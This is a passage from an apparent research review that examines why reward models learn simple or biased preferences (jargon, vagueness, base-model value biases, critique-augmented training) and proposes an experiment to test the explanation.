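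Jargon is a better example of a learned mistake, because people did not show the same preference for it in the rewritten pairs. Jargon may have accompanied detail or expertise in the training data, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself, as in the earlier example of length and accuracy. But the imbalance was small, and all four models learned from the same dataset, so these correlations cannot establish that the imbalance caused the preference.

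The researchers therefore changed the data. They found Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given property, had GPT-4o add the property to the rejected response, and kept the original winner as the preferred response. They then mixed the edited pairs with examples from Chatbot Arena and trained the existing reward models further on the mixture.

| Property | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
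|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the property fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The extra training moved the models further from people's judgements on sycophancy and structure. Beforehand, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, but the new pairs taught them to penalise both properties. So the added data seem to have changed preferences even for properties the models had not favoured more than people did.

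This comparison isolates the effect less well than reversing labels. The original rejected response was already worse than the winner, and GPT-4o's rewriting may have left other traces that a model could learn to penalise. The extra training and the Chatbot Arena pairs could also have contributed. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but comparing with models given the same extra training without the rewritten responses would isolate the effect better.

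### Adding explanations to the choices

A preference label contains much less information than a written explanation. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding explanations changes a reward model's hidden states. Their model scores edited images, not written answers. It receives an original image, an instruction, such as to remove a person from the background, and the edited result.

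The researchers trained one version only to predict which edit people preferred. Another version, called JRM, also learned to generate critiques that GPT-5 had written for the same 200,000 training samples. These critiques discussed whether the edit followed the instruction, whether the rest of the image stayed intact, and whether there were visible flaws. A control version learned to generate captions that described the edit without judging it. All three versions used the same images, preference labels and architecture, and none needed to generate text when scoring an image.

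The table compares how widely the hidden states spread over different directions. Spectral entropy measures how evenly they spread, and effective rank is normally e raised to the spectral entropy.

| Training signal | Effective rank | Spectral entropy | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 46.86 | 3.8472 | 79.2% |
| Choices and captions | 78.67 | 4.1023 | 82.3% |
| Choices and critiques | 91.77 | 4.5193 | 85.1% |

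The effective rank almost doubled with critiques, although the preference labels did not change. This is evidence that the simplicity of hidden states does not depend only on preference labels.

It is less clear how much of the increase came from evaluation. Entropy and effective rank fit the usual formula in the first and third rows, but the captions' entropy of 4.1023 corresponds to an effective rank of about 60.5, not the 78.67 listed. One of the two caption figures is therefore probably wrong. Captions produced 71% of the increase that critiques did if the effective rank is correct, but only 30% if the entropy is correct.

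The effective rank could also rise without the reward model gaining any preferences. Writing captions or critiques requires information about objects, positions and lighting, so training may add directions for these to the hidden state, at right angles to the reward direction. These directions would raise the effective rank without changing which images the model prefers.

The accuracy results show that relevant explanations help. When the researchers shuffled the critiques so they no longer matched the images, accuracy fell to 68.3%, well below training on choices alone. Critiques that GPT-5 wrote without knowing the human score gave 84.0%, so most of the benefit did not depend on revealing that score. It would be useful to know whether the effective rank also rose after training on shuffled critiques, because a rise would show that a high rank is not a sign of better judgement.

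Yang and colleagues suggest that explanations prevent the hidden states from collapsing onto shallow features. Testing this requires measuring the network's effective rank before either kind of training. Without that measurement, we can't rule out that training on choices alone left the rank roughly unchanged and that critiques raised it.

### Training different base models on the same pairs

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models trained on the same preference pairs can have consistently different preferences if they start from different base models. The data alone therefore doesn't determine what a reward model prefers.

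They first studied ten published reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared how the models scored many possible answers. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In both groups, the ten highest-scoring words included more about communion than agency on average (3.67 against 2.33 for Llama-based models, and 5 against 0 for Gemma-based models).

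The underlying language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. Pretraining is therefore a likely source. But the published reward models had also been trained differently, so the researchers trained their own.

The researchers trained two reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference pairs and training settings. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest early in training, narrowed until about a third of the way through, then levelled off without closing. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the final gap. The researchers estimate that largely removing it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third reward model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the others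 after training on 100,000 pairs.

The results fit the earlier analysis of properties that never differ within a pair. People rarely choose between "love" and "freedom" in ordinary preference data, so the labels provide little information about how to score those words, and the scores can come from pretraining instead. The results do not show that a base model would have as much influence over preferences that thousands of pairs measure directly, such as a preference for relevant answers.

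The training method may also have helped the differences persist. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which restricts how training can change the network's weight matrices. Training all the parameters freely might have removed more of the inherited preference or distorted it in some other way.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the base model (Qwen or Llama), the dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and the training method (DPO or PPO), for eight combinations in total. In the test, a speaker privately rated something like a friend's cake from one to five stars, then had to comment on it. The researchers used the models' word choices to estimate how much weight the models placed on being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two.

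These weights changed most during the first quarter of preference training, but the base model had a more persistent effect than the dataset or method. The comparison may understate the effect of the preference labels, because every PPO run used ArmoRM as its reward model. In those runs, a dataset could influence the result through its prompts and the preferred responses used for initial fine-tuning, but its labels did not train the reward model.

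A base model can also affect which writing style a reward model scores highly. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models rank responses from their own base model, or from a related one, somewhat higher than other reward models do. This difference remained when the researchers separated reward models by training dataset. Training on preference data from the Tulu project also increased the preference for responses from Tulu models.

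### What the base model adds to accuracy

The base model also affects how well a reward model predicts choices. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models on the same HelpSteer2 preference data, choosing the best learning rate for each. In each size group, the best model scored 3 to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama 3 model that developers would usually choose.

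They also compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through different training before learning from the preference pairs:

| Starting model | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |

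The starting model hardly affected accuracy on ordinary chat but changed accuracy on safety by about 20 points. HelpSteer2 may contain enough information to teach almost any of these models to recognise a good chat response, whereas good safety judgements seem to depend more on what the model learned before preference training. This supports the idea that preference training partly reuses an existing representation.

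None of these comparisons measured whether one base model produces a simpler preference than another. Two reward models could each depend on three properties but favour different ones, or have similar accuracy while depending on different numbers of properties.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

Testing the explanation requires changing how many factors determine the labels while keeping the prompts, responses and base model fixed. Researchers could begin with responses that vary independently in, say, 16 properties, including accuracy, politeness, humour and the use of examples. They would then use a written rule to generate the labels.

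Let z_j be the difference between responses A and B in property j, scaled to have a variance of 1. For a randomly selected set of k properties, the rule could be

P(A preferred) = σ((2/√k) Σ z_j),

where the sum includes only the selected properties. The researchers would create datasets with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, using exactly the same response pairs each time. They would repeat this with different selections, since a base model may represent some properties better than others.

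The factor 2/√k keeps the labels about equally predictable as k grows. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the total margin has the same distribution for every k. Without it, adding properties would also make the labels less noisy, so the experiment would change two things at once. But each property's influence becomes weaker as k grows. A one-unit advantage in a single property gives an 88% chance of winning when k = 1, 73% when k = 4 and 62% when k = 16. The researchers would therefore need to try several dataset sizes to distinguish a model that cannot represent many properties from one that has not seen enough examples to learn them.

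After training, researchers could change one property at a time in new responses and measure the effect on the model's score, to see how many of the planted properties it had learned to reward. They could also remove directions from the hidden states in earlier layers and count how many they must remove before the model can no longer predict the labels. Repeating these measurements on the base model would show what was there before training, and repeating them on models trained with shuffled labels would show what the measuring method produces by itself.

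Even with 16 properties, a model might need only one hidden-state direction to follow this rule, because a single direction can combine many properties. A second set of labels should therefore favor different properties for different prompts, such as accuracy for coding questions and warmth for personal ones. Experimenters could then vary the number of combinations while keeping the responses the same.

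If simple data cause simple representations, the number of directions needed to predict the second set of labels should rise with the number of combinations. If pretraining matters more, that number should change little with the labels but differ between base models. If the scalar output is responsible, earlier layers might use more directions while the final score still depends on only one.

Existing studies contain parts of this design. Singhal and colleagues used a reward with only one factor, length, but measured the resulting answers, not the hidden states. Yang and colleagues measured hidden states after enriching the feedback, but did not control how many factors the critiques contained.

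Eldagla and colleagues came closest to testing this question, using artificial users. In one version of their test, they varied how much the users' preferences differed while keeping the pool of responses fixed. They did not vary the number of factors in a shared preference, and they read frozen hidden states, so their method could not show whether different labels would change the representation.

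Their planted concepts differed fivefold in scale, so users with seemingly distinct preferences could have reward directions with a cosine of about 0.95. An experiment on the number of factors would need to check for this problem, because its 16 nominal factors might amount to only a few.
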